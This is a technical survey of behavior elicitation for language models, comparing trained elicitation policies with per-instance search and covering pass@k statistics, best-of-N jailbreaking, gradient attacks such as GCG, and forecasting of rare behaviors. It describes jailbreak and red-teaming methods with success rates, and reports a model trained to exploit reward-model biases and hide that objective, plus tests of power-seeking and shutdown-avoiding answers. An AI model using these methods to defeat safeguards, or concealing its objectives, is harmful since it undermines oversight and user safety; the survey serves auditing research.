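# Trained elicitation policies versus fresh search for eliciting language model behaviors

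## The elicitation task and where the compute goes

Behavior elicitation is the task of finding inputs that make a language model show a specified behavior. Developers and outside auditors do this because a model that handles ordinary requests well may still invent facts, flatter a user or ignore an instruction on other inputs. Red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that bring out harmful output, is a special case. The auditor changes only the input to the model being tested, called the target model, and leaves its weights fixed.

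A fixed list of test prompts goes out of date quickly and can then miss weaknesses that a model still has. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 73 conversations in which the user wrongly objects to a correct answer. The conversations came from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark from February 2024, and Llama gave way in none of them. It gave way about 46% of the time when the objections came from a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to write them.

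Suppose an auditor has one target model and 40 written descriptions of behaviors, such as "the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects." For each description, she wants a prompt that elicits the behavior, or a fair idea of how hard it is to find one. She can run a separate optimization for each description, with nothing carried over between them, which is per-instance search. Or she can train a single model, called an elicitation policy or, in some papers, an investigator, that takes any description as input and outputs prompts for it. Per-instance search uses compute for 40 separate optimizations, while the policy uses most of its compute once, in training, before the auditor has looked at any particular case.

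### The task in symbols

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and p_m(y|x) for the probability that the target m answers x with y. A description r usually takes the form of a rubric, a natural-language statement of what counts as the behavior. A judge, which may be a language model or a simple program, compares the response with the rubric and returns a score S_r(x,y), here between 0 and 1. The worth of a prompt is its expected score:

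$$J_r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_m(\cdot\mid x)}\,[S_r(x,y)]$$

In the auditor's example, x is the whole conversation up to the user's last objection. With a yes-or-no judge, J_r(x) = 0.3 means the target gives in to the objection three times in ten. For this behavior, Huang and colleagues used the simplest kind of judge, a program that looks for particular wording, such as an admission of a mistake after a correct answer.

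*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) separates two versions of the task. In string elicitation, the auditor looks for the prompt x that maximizes p_m(y|x), the probability that the target model m responds with an exact string y. To get "over the lazy dog", for example, she can prompt the model with "The quick brown fox jumps" or ask it to repeat the phrase. In rubric elicitation, she looks for a prompt that gets any response fitting a given description. One description used in the paper is that the response supports the false claim that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen.

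The string task is formally a rubric task whose judge gives 1 to a single text and 0 to everything else, but the two differ considerably in practice. An auditor with access to the target's probabilities can compute p_m(y|x) for a given string even when it is one in a billion, so she can tell a bad prompt from a slightly better one. She can't list every response that satisfies a rubric, so she has to sample responses and score them, and when the behavior is rare, nearly all the scores are zero. Both tasks also have a trivial solution, which is to tell the target what to say, but repeating a false sentence on request shows only that the target can repeat text. To discourage such prompts, Li and colleagues add one term to the objective that rewards variety among prompts and another that favors natural text over the gibberish that some optimizers produce.

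### One maximum per behavior, or one policy for all

Per-instance search solves a separate problem for each r:

$$x^{*}_r=\arg\max_x J_r(x)$$

A policy π_θ(x|r), with weights θ, is instead the solution of one problem over a distribution P of descriptions:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r)}\,[J_r(x)]$$

The maximization in the second formula is over weights and happens once. Each new description then requires a pass through the network, plus any queries the auditor uses to check the result. Li and colleagues use the logarithm of the score instead of the score itself, so raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

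The second approach is usually called "amortized" because the compute is spent once, in training, and reused, so each new behavior takes little more. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to variational inference, a branch of statistics. There a researcher has a model in which hidden causes produce observations, and wants to know which causes are probable for each observation. The exact answer is usually infeasible to compute, so she fits an approximate distribution by optimization. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that each new observation requires a completely new optimization. Amortized inference replaces these optimizations with one network that maps any observation directly to its approximate distribution. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Amos reports that the network takes 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from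 scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. He gives this as a 25,000-fold speedup, though the rounded times give 20,000, and the comparison excludes the time spent training the network.

For elicitation the link is mathematical, with the response as the observation and the prompt as its hidden cause. Li and colleagues show that if both of their added terms have a weight of one, their string objective is the standard objective of variational inference, and its ideal solution is p_m(x|y), the distribution of prompts that would have led to that response.

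The price is that one network must serve every case, so it can do worse on any one of them. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\,[\max_x J_r(x)]\ \ge\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r)}\,[J_r(x)]$$

and the difference between the two sides is the amortization gap. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the move from left to right as pulling the maximum out of the expectation. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap for networks that compress images into a short code. They trained the shared network, then optimized the approximation again for each image separately and recorded the improvement. With the simpler of their two approximations it came to 1.3 nats (a unit of log-probability) on handwritten digits, 4.2 on pictures of clothing and 37.5 on small photographs.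 As shares of the total inference error these are 48%, 58% and 72%, so the gap mattered more as the data became harder. A larger network narrowed it to 1.1 and 3.1 nats on the first two sets. All these figures come from images in the training set, which means that unfamiliarity had no part in them; an elicitation policy that meets a held-out behavior, one absent from its training, faces that difficulty as well. Statisticians are still working on the problem: *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) uses a second network to adjust the shared one for each input.

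The inequality compares a policy with a perfect search. Gradient ascent can come close to that for an image code, which is a short list of continuous numbers. But prompts are discrete, and their number grows exponentially with length, so no search can be sure of finding the best one. A search with a limited budget may therefore do worse than a policy trained on related behaviors, and the inequality doesn't determine which does better.

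A method can also combine a trained policy with search. Amos calls a method fully amortized if, once trained, it never evaluates the objective for the case at hand, and semi-amortized if it does. Li and colleagues draw 25 prompts from their policy and keep the one that makes the target most likely to give the desired response. This small best-of-N search after training makes their method semi-amortized.

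### Levels of reuse

Several approaches fall between a search that starts from scratch on each problem and a single policy that works for every behavior. They differ in which problems benefit from work done on others.

| Effort carries over between | In the auditor's case | Methods that can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for one test case | The scores of ten failed objections to one answer shape the eleventh | Any search that uses its scores |
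| Test cases of one behavior | An objection that works on a tennis question also works on a geography question | Reinforcement learning on one behavior |
| Behaviors | Practice at making the target drop a correct answer helps in making it forget a user's stated preference | A policy that takes the description as input |
| Targets | Prompts found on one model also work on its successor | Any method, to the extent that its prompts transfer |

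Independent repeated sampling reaches none of these levels, since each draw ignores the ones before it.

Reinforcement learning for a single behavior falls between the auditor's two options, because the trained policy can be reused within that behavior but not for others. Huang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of their tasks, one of which was to make the target model abandon a correct answer when the user objects. When they trained on just one of that task's 73 test cases, with Mistral 7B v0.3 as the target, the policies still reached an average success rate of about 30%, though the rate varied widely with the case chosen. These runs are better evidence of reuse than the main experiment, which trained and scored the policy on the same 73 cases. Its headline rates measure how well the optimization went and are weak evidence about new cases. Each new description on the auditor's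 list also needs its own training run. For a list of 40, the method is therefore a separate search over a network's weights for each description, and each search produces a distribution of prompts, where other searches return a single prompt.

Huang and colleagues likewise distinguish queries that go into a general training set, which can serve many test objectives, from queries used to train on one objective, which serve only that one. They fine-tuned their general model once per target on 140,000 ordinary conversations, then used it for all the tasks. It averaged about 10% on the objection task, compared with 45% for the specialized policies, and scored zero on a task about remembering the user's preferences. The general and specialized models also differ in training method, so breadth alone may not explain the gap. Broader training does not always have to lower success. *Discovering Jailbreaks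 via Curriculum of Models* (2026) studies investigators for single behaviors separately from investigators trained jointly on eight behaviors and tested on 39 others. It suggests that a mix of easy and hard behaviors can act as a natural curriculum, in which success on the easy ones helps with the rest. If so, joint training can make it possible to elicit some behaviors, as well as reduce the compute needed.

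### How an auditor trains a policy

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on pairs of input and desired output, adjusting its weights to make the desired outputs more probable. The auditor has no stock of good prompts for the policy to imitate, so Li and colleagues feed the target ordinary prompts, record its responses, and fine-tune the policy on the reversed pairs, with the response as input and the prompt as output. Each pair requires one query. The resulting policy writes prompts on the right subject, but they do not reliably produce the response, because imitation training does not reward the policy for succeeding.

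Reinforcement learning supplies one. The policy proposes prompts, the target answers them, the judge scores the answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring prompts more probable. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. For each input it draws a group of G outputs, collects their rewards r_1 to r_G (numbers here, not descriptions), and gives every token of output i the advantage

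$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with rewards above the group average more probable and those with rewards below it less probable. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. To keep training stable, GRPO limits the size of each update, and its original version also penalizes drift from a reference model.

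Suppose the auditor's policy writes eight objections to one correct answer, and one of them makes the target abandon that answer. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful objection gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Had four of the eight succeeded, the advantages would be 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to inputs on which nearly all tries fail or nearly all succeed, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy gets no learning signal from the eight queries. Large groups make this sparse-reward problem less likely, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, but in elicitation every sample requires at least one more query to the target.

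Preference optimization needs only comparisons. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the training data consist of pairs with a winner and a loser. For elicitation these are two prompts for the same description, x^w and x^l, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid r)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid r)}\right)$$

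where σ is the logistic function, π_ref a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned policy before this stage, and β sets how strongly the method holds the policy to that reference. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the usual aim of reinforcement learning, high reward with a penalty for leaving the reference. The best policy under that aim has a known form, which allows them to write the reward in terms of the policy; one quantity in it is too expensive to compute, but it cancels when they subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. They had human preferences between responses in mind. Li and colleagues rank prompts instead, by the probability that the target gives the wanted response, and only the order counts: a prompt that succeeds once in a thousand tries still beats one that succeeds once in a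 million. They also collect new pairs from the current policy after each round, where the original method works from a fixed set.

### Access to the target

The auditor's access to the target model, which its owner controls, determines which of these methods she can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access adds only a limited view of the model's inner workings.

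Search that follows the target's gradients needs white-box access. The string reward p_m(y|x) needs grey-box access, because it uses the target's token probabilities, while a judge that scores finished responses needs only their text. Training a policy by reinforcement learning requires no further access, because the gradients in GRPO and DPO pass through the auditor's own policy and not through the target. An auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its responses can therefore still train a policy against it using a judge's scores, if she can pay for the queries.

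Auditors of commercial models can often expect only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least this much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places full access to activations, gradients and token scores at the third of its access levels, and notes that outside evaluators have not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. The auditor with 40 descriptions may therefore have to skip gradient search, or run it on an open model and hope that the prompts transfer to the closed one.

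## Starting with repeated sampling

The auditor can begin on her 40 descriptions without training or optimization. She gives a description to an ordinary language model, asks it for prompts that might elicit the behavior, sends each prompt to the target, and has a judge score the response. This requires only black-box access to the target.

Repeated sampling may be enough for common behaviors. For rarer ones, it gives a success rate per try, and without that rate a researcher can't tell whether a search or a trained policy is worth the extra effort. Li and colleagues, for example, found that a sampler they had only fine-tuned performed about the same as a policy they had refined by preference training. The rate also shows how often reinforcement learning would have a success to learn from. If 2% of prompts succeed, a group of eight contains a success only about 15% of the time, and GRPO gets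 no learning signal from the other 85% of groups.

### Setting up the run

The request to the prompt-writing model should contain the description, the context the target will see, and a rule against telling the target what to say. For the wrongful objection, the auditor supplies a question and the target's correct answer, then asks for a user reply that disputes the answer without ordering the target to change it.

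She should also vary the request, because a model that receives the same request a hundred times tends to write much the same prompt. She can change the user's tone, the reason for the objection and the subject of the question. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit variation can bring in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing safeguards, and made small random changes to the text of each that left it readable. On three leading models of the time, 500 altered versions of each request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 repeats of the original. They found no pattern among the changes that worked, so they attribute the improvement to the variety itself.

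A fixed number of queries is also more likely to elicit the behavior when each query uses a new prompt. Let q be the probability that a particular prompt succeeds, with average p over all the prompts the model might write. If the auditor draws M responses to one prompt, they all fail with probability E[(1−q)^M]. This is never less than (1−p)^M, the probability that all M fail when each response is to a separate prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a paper on the statistics of best-of-N, reports that Hughes and colleagues saw no gain in efficiency from drawing several responses per prompt.

 

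Repeated sampling is useful after a prompt has succeeded, to measure how reliable it is. When Hughes and colleagues retried prompts that had worked once on the same model, the prompts worked in 15% to 46% of tries, depending on the model.

Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model picks the most probable word nearly every time. The prompt-writing model needs a temperature high enough to give varied prompts, often 1. The target should run at the temperature its users get, because p depends on it. In the text experiments of Hughes and colleagues, lowering the target's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

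Before starting, the auditor fixes N, the number of tries per description. She keeps the prompt, response and score of every try. If she only wants one working prompt, she can stop at the first success, but the ratio of successes to tries will then overstate p. With a true p of 2%, the ratio averages about 8% across runs that stop at the first success, because a few lucky early successes produce very high ratios. If she later decides to train a policy, she can use the failures as the losing prompts in preference pairs.

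### From counts to pass@k

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 2%, pass@25 is about 40%. The number of tries needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p:

| p per try | pass@25 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | Tries for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
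| 2% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |

The auditor doesn't know p. She knows that c of her n tries succeeded, and putting c/n in place of p gives values of pass@k that are too low on average, because (1−p)^k is a convex function of p. The standard estimator has no such bias:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k tries, picked at random from the n she made, all fail. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, credit the estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. The estimator requires n to be at least k.

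Suppose 3 of 256 objections made the target drop its correct answer. For k = 32 the estimator gives

$$1-\frac{224\cdot 223\cdot 222}{256\cdot 255\cdot 254}\approx 33\%$$

while the simple substitution gives 31%. Three successes are thin evidence, however. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.24% to 3.4%, which puts pass@32 anywhere from 7% to 67%.

### Why an average rate misleads

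Suppose that 20 of the auditor's 40 behaviors have p = 10% and the other 20 have p = 0. The average is 5%, and a single behavior with p = 5% would have a pass@100 of over 99%. But the true average of pass@100 over her list is about 50%, because 100 tries almost always elicit the first 20 behaviors and never elicit the rest. She has to compute pass@k for each behavior and then average:

$$\text{pass}_{\mathcal D}\text{@}k=\mathbb{E}_{i}\,[\,1-(1-p_i)^k\,]$$

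For k above 1, this is always lower than the value at the average p, unless all the behaviors have the same p.

Success rates can also vary within one description. A target may give in to one objection in ten about history but never about arithmetic, so the auditor should also keep counts for each test case. Some of this difficulty seems to depend on the behavior more than on the target. Hughes and colleagues ranked their 159 requests by the number of tries each one took. The rank correlations between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with a different kind of defense.

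### Best-of-N curves

Much of the interest in large N goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied repeated sampling as a way to solve problems. On a set of real software faults, the share that one model could fix rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Hughes and colleagues found a similar rise when they tested safeguards later that year.

They drew up to 10,000 altered versions of each request. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers reviewed by hand every response it flagged. Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 tries per request and 78% after 10,000, compared with 0.6% for a single unaltered request. GPT-4o reached 89% after 10,000. It had already reached about 50% after 100, in a run that cost $9. These are models from 2024, and the rates say little about current ones, but the shape of the curve has held researchers'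 attention. Hughes and colleagues fitted

$$-\log(\text{success}) = aN^{-b}$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Between the two Claude figures, b is about 0.28, so ten times as many tries roughly halves the left-hand side. Near full success the left-hand side is almost equal to the failure rate.

Predictions of success at 10,000 tries, based on only the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. They were consistently too low for models whose final success was high. Extrapolating tenfold saves most of the queries, but it is a modest test of the law.

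The average failure rate follows a power law, even though the formula for pass@k has failure on any single request falling exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential fall for individual requests in the data from both studies. The average falls more slowly because a few requests with tiny p remain unsolved long after the others. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears in the average when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k tries is 1/(k+1), or about 1% at k = 100. If every request had p = 50%, the rate at k = 100 would be below one in 10^30.

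This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. Sampling had succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests left to slow the average. Any finite list has a hardest request, and if its p is above zero, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* likewise says that the late exponential stretch other researchers have seen is due to the finite size of the datasets. It also disputes that success follows a clean power law before that point.

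### Better forecasts and their limits

Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting a line to the curve. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. Moderately hard items can also dominate the curve at small k and hide the slower decline that the hardest items cause at larger k. In their tests, which used 10,000 tries per item to establish the true values, fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

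They instead fit a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to the values of p across items, using the raw counts of successes and tries. From the fitted distribution they compute pass@k for any k. They also give each new try to the item with the fewest successes so far, since an item with 30 successes in 100 tries has little effect on forecasts at large k. Together, the two methods predicted better than earlier methods on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data. On synthetic data, the uneven allocation helped most when a few items were much harder than the rest, but they could not isolate its benefit on the real data.

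Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar forecast with three attack methods, two targets and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success at 1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. Substituting each request's observed rate for its p gave an error of 12.04 points. The substitution does badly because a request with no success in 100 tries gets p = 0, and so counts as a failure at every larger N. Their own method starts from the observed success at n and shrinks the remaining failure:

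$$\text{success at }N \approx 1-(1-\text{success at }n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here α comes from the fitted beta distribution. If half the behaviors have not been elicited after 100 tries and α = 0.3, the forecast is that about 75% will have been elicited after 1,000 tries.

The same experiments show how a single-try comparison can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text beat random changes to the request on the first try, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had reached 93% and the trained model had reached 75%. The trained model had trained against Llama 3 8B, so this result shows how a policy performs on an unfamiliar target. Another trained attacker, Jailbreak-R1, reached almost 100%.

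Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that such a forecast generally requires assuming a shape for the distribution of p, because n tries per item do not determine pass@k for k above n. Adding more items does not help. Using the public 10,000-sample data from Brown and colleagues, they calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 consistent with the counts from 16 tries per item. The highest was between 1.5 and over 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and problem set. With 64 tries, the range shrank to about 3% for each of the two models they analyzed on competition mathematics problems.

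The assumed shape of the distribution can also be wrong. In one set of 127 school mathematics problems, one problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while all the others were above 20%. A beta distribution fits such an outlier poorly. When Singh and Singh used lightly smoothed success rates as the reference, the forecast understated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85.

They also give a bound that assumes no particular shape for the distribution of success rates across items. If [a, b] is a confidence interval for the share of items with no success in n tries, the average chance that all k tries fail, for a larger k, lies between a^(k/n) and b. Suppose 20 of the auditor's 40 behaviors show no success in 100 tries, and she treats the 40 as a random sample of the behaviors she cares about. The 95% interval for the share is 34% to 66%, so the average chance of failure at 1,000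 tries could be from 0.002% to 66%. The low end applies if all behaviors are about equally hard, and the high end if many of them never occur.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

For a developer about to release a model, the most effective prompt among many may matter more than the average one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred prompts to forecast how effective that top prompt will be. They measure the probability p that each prompt elicits the behavior, which is J_r(x) with a yes-or-no judge, and look at how the highest values grow as they add prompts. In their forecasting model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the top prompt by the same factor. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values.

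Suppose the top 1% of prompts have p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps gives 5.2 and then 3.9, so the best of 100,000 prompts should succeed about 2% of the time.

In tests of harmful requests, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000, and the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or keep it from being shut down, and varied the instructions that set its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the undesired answer were off by 0.05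 on average, or by 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the small sample had made that answer more likely than the alternative.

An auditor can use the same forecast to choose a prompt-writing model. In 223 comparisons between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, choosing by the forecast gave the better option 63% of the time. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. All of these tests drew the small and large samples from the same distribution, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

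Measuring a small p for even one prompt takes many samples. At p = 1 in 10,000, 500 responses contain no success 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples. The method samples from an altered version of the target in which the behavior is more common, then reweights the results to match the original. Altering the target requires access to its internals, so an auditor with black-box access can't use this method.

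### When every try fails

If none of n tries succeeds, the auditor can still set an upper limit on p. The largest p that would give zero successes at least 5% of the time satisfies (1−p)^n = 0.05, and so

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If all 100 samples fail, she can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%. This does not rule out the behavior appearing at larger budgets, because at p = 3% a success within 1,000 tries is almost certain. The limit also covers only one behavior. For 95% confidence that the limits for all 40 behaviors hold together, she must raise each limit to about 6.7/n.

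The limit applies only to the distribution of prompts she sampled from, which may not include the prompts that elicit the behavior. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a hard case in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. One is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then trained the model not to reveal this objective.

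In 100 conversations testing the concealment, Claude devised a strategy and questioned the model over three turns. This drew out admissions before the concealment training, but afterwards the rate was close to zero, even when Claude knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's replies. The concealment training had used conversations from the same procedure, which partly explains the failure. But two sampling methods not used in the training also had rates near zero in 100 samples each. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it complete a third-person passage about the assistant.

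On the original version of this model, writing the user's message had succeeded in 1.2% of samples and the third-person method in 11.4%. At a true rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no admission about 30% of the time, so a near-zero result for the first method can't show that the replication conceals better than the original. At 11.4%, the chance of no admission is below one in 100,000, so the difference for the third-person method is real.

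Whether sampling succeeds also depends on which behavior the auditor describes. Sampling failed to elicit an admission of the objective, but the model went on exploiting the biases after the concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure this with ordinary requests, such as one for a salad dressing. An auditor whose list included "adds chocolate to recipes where it does not belong" could have found that behavior by plain sampling, but she would have needed a reason to list it.

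## Searching afresh for each behavior

A search uses the results of earlier tries to choose later ones, whereas repeated sampling makes each try independently. Search can therefore reach prompts that a prompt-writing model would almost never produce by chance. The main methods differ in the information they need from each failed try. Gradient search needs derivatives computed inside the target model, evolutionary search needs one numerical score per prompt, and refinement by a language model needs only the text of the response.

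### Gradient search over tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A gradient search treats the prompt as a row of slots with one token in each, and swaps tokens until the target is likely to produce a chosen string y*. For the wrongful objection, the auditor might choose "You're right, I made a mistake." The search minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal L(x)=-\log p_m(y^*\mid x)=-\sum_{t}\log p_m(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

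where y*_t is the t-th token of the string. The loss falls as the string becomes more probable, even while the string is still too rare to turn up in a sample.

Trying every swap would cost too much. With 20 slots and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 640,000 prompts differ from the current one by a single token. The gradient gives a rough ranking of them. The model represents each token by a one-hot vector e, which has a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. The model's calculations also work for values between 0 and 1, so the auditor can differentiate the loss with respect to e. The estimated loss after replacing token x_i with token v is

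$$\mathcal L(x_{i\to v})\approx\mathcal L(x)+(e_v-e_{x_i})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal L(x)$$

A single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. The estimate is approximate because the gradient describes a very small step toward v rather than a complete swap, so the search must then run the target on promising candidates to find their true loss.

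Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, used this kind of search for auditing and let the output vary along with the prompt. Their method, ARCA, looks for a prompt x and an output o that maximize

$$\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p_m(o\mid x)$$

Here φ scores the pair for the behavior, for example by how French the prompt is and how English the output is. The second term, with weight λ, favors outputs that the target would give. ARCA works through the prompt and the output one slot at a time. It ranks the vocabulary for each slot with an approximation like the one above, computes the exact objective for the top few tokens, and keeps the best one.

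Varying the output helps with rare behaviors, because the search can move the output toward the behavior before any prompt produces it. When the task was to find inoffensive prompts with offensive completions, ARCA reliably succeeded, while AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient search, never did. The gap was smaller when the output was fixed in advance as the name of a US senator, with ARCA succeeding 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58% on GPT-2, a 2019 model.

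The score φ has to be hard to satisfy without producing the behavior. When Jones and colleagues used a neural classifier to measure offensiveness, the search returned inoffensive text with high scores. They replaced the classifier with a sum of scores for single tokens, which works for detecting offensive words or identifying the language of a text. Such a sum cannot measure whether a model gave up a correct answer. Their list of open problems includes failures that no single objective can specify.

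Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which later papers on search commonly use as a baseline. Each step uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each of 20 slots, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the target on each resulting prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A run of 500 steps therefore needs

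$$500\times 512=256{,}000$$

forward passes, plus 500 backward passes. For the auditor's 40 behaviors, that comes to about 10 million. Each forward pass only scores a given string, which takes less computation than writing a response, but the backward passes require white-box access.

AutoPrompt uses nearly the same loop as GCG, but it picks one slot per step and tries replacements only there. With 512 candidates per step for both methods, GCG made Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 57% and 3%. The strings averaged 16 tokens, so gradient search is a strong method for eliciting exact strings when you have full access to a small model.

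A long run can also overfit its prompt to the models it searches on. Zou and colleagues tested their prompts on other models as the run progressed. Success on those models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the original models did not get worse.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, tried to reduce the computation by relaxing the rule of one token per slot. Each slot holds a non-negative weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the weights in a slot add up to 1. The method moves all the weights along the gradient at once. It then replaces each slot's weights with the nearest non-negative weights that add up to 1, a step called projection, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A second projection concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. After each step, the method builds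 a real prompt from the heaviest token in every slot, computes its loss, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss so far.

After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna 7B, this method succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83%, and an older relaxation on 40%. In the best case, it matched GCG's results with about a tenth of the computation. The test of success was lenient because it only checked for set phrases. The method's main difficulty is converting mixtures of tokens back into real tokens. A mixture with a very low loss may become a poor prompt, and Geisler and colleagues report that the search can take many steps to improve on the best real prompt it has found.

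### Why a fixed string suits rubrics poorly

GCG needs a string, but the auditor has rubrics. In jailbreak tests, researchers usually get around this by using the opening words of a compliant answer as the string. They expect a model that has begun to comply to carry on. To see when this works, split the value of a prompt according to whether the response begins with y*:

$$J_r(x)=p_m(y^*\mid x)\,a(x)+\big(1-p_m(y^*\mid x)\big)\,b(x)$$

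Here a(x) is the average score of responses that begin with the string, and b(x) is the average score of all other responses. The search raises p_m(y*|x) and ignores a(x) and b(x).

Suppose the auditor's search makes "You're right, I made a mistake" 60% likely. If the target then usually apologizes for its wording and repeats the same correct answer, a(x) may be only 5%, and the string adds 3 percentage points to J_r. If the target correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and then replies "Fair point, it must be Sydney", it shows the behavior in full, but the loss does not count it. For a behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes where it does not belong, no opening phrase would indicate the behavior.

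Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a real case of the first problem. GCG found a prompt that made Gemma 1.1 7B begin with the chosen opening more than 60% of the time, and the model then finished the response harmlessly. They replaced the string loss with the expected judge score, which is J_r(x) itself. Reinforcement learning has a standard estimator for the gradient of such an average, called REINFORCE. For K sampled responses, and up to a constant factor, it is

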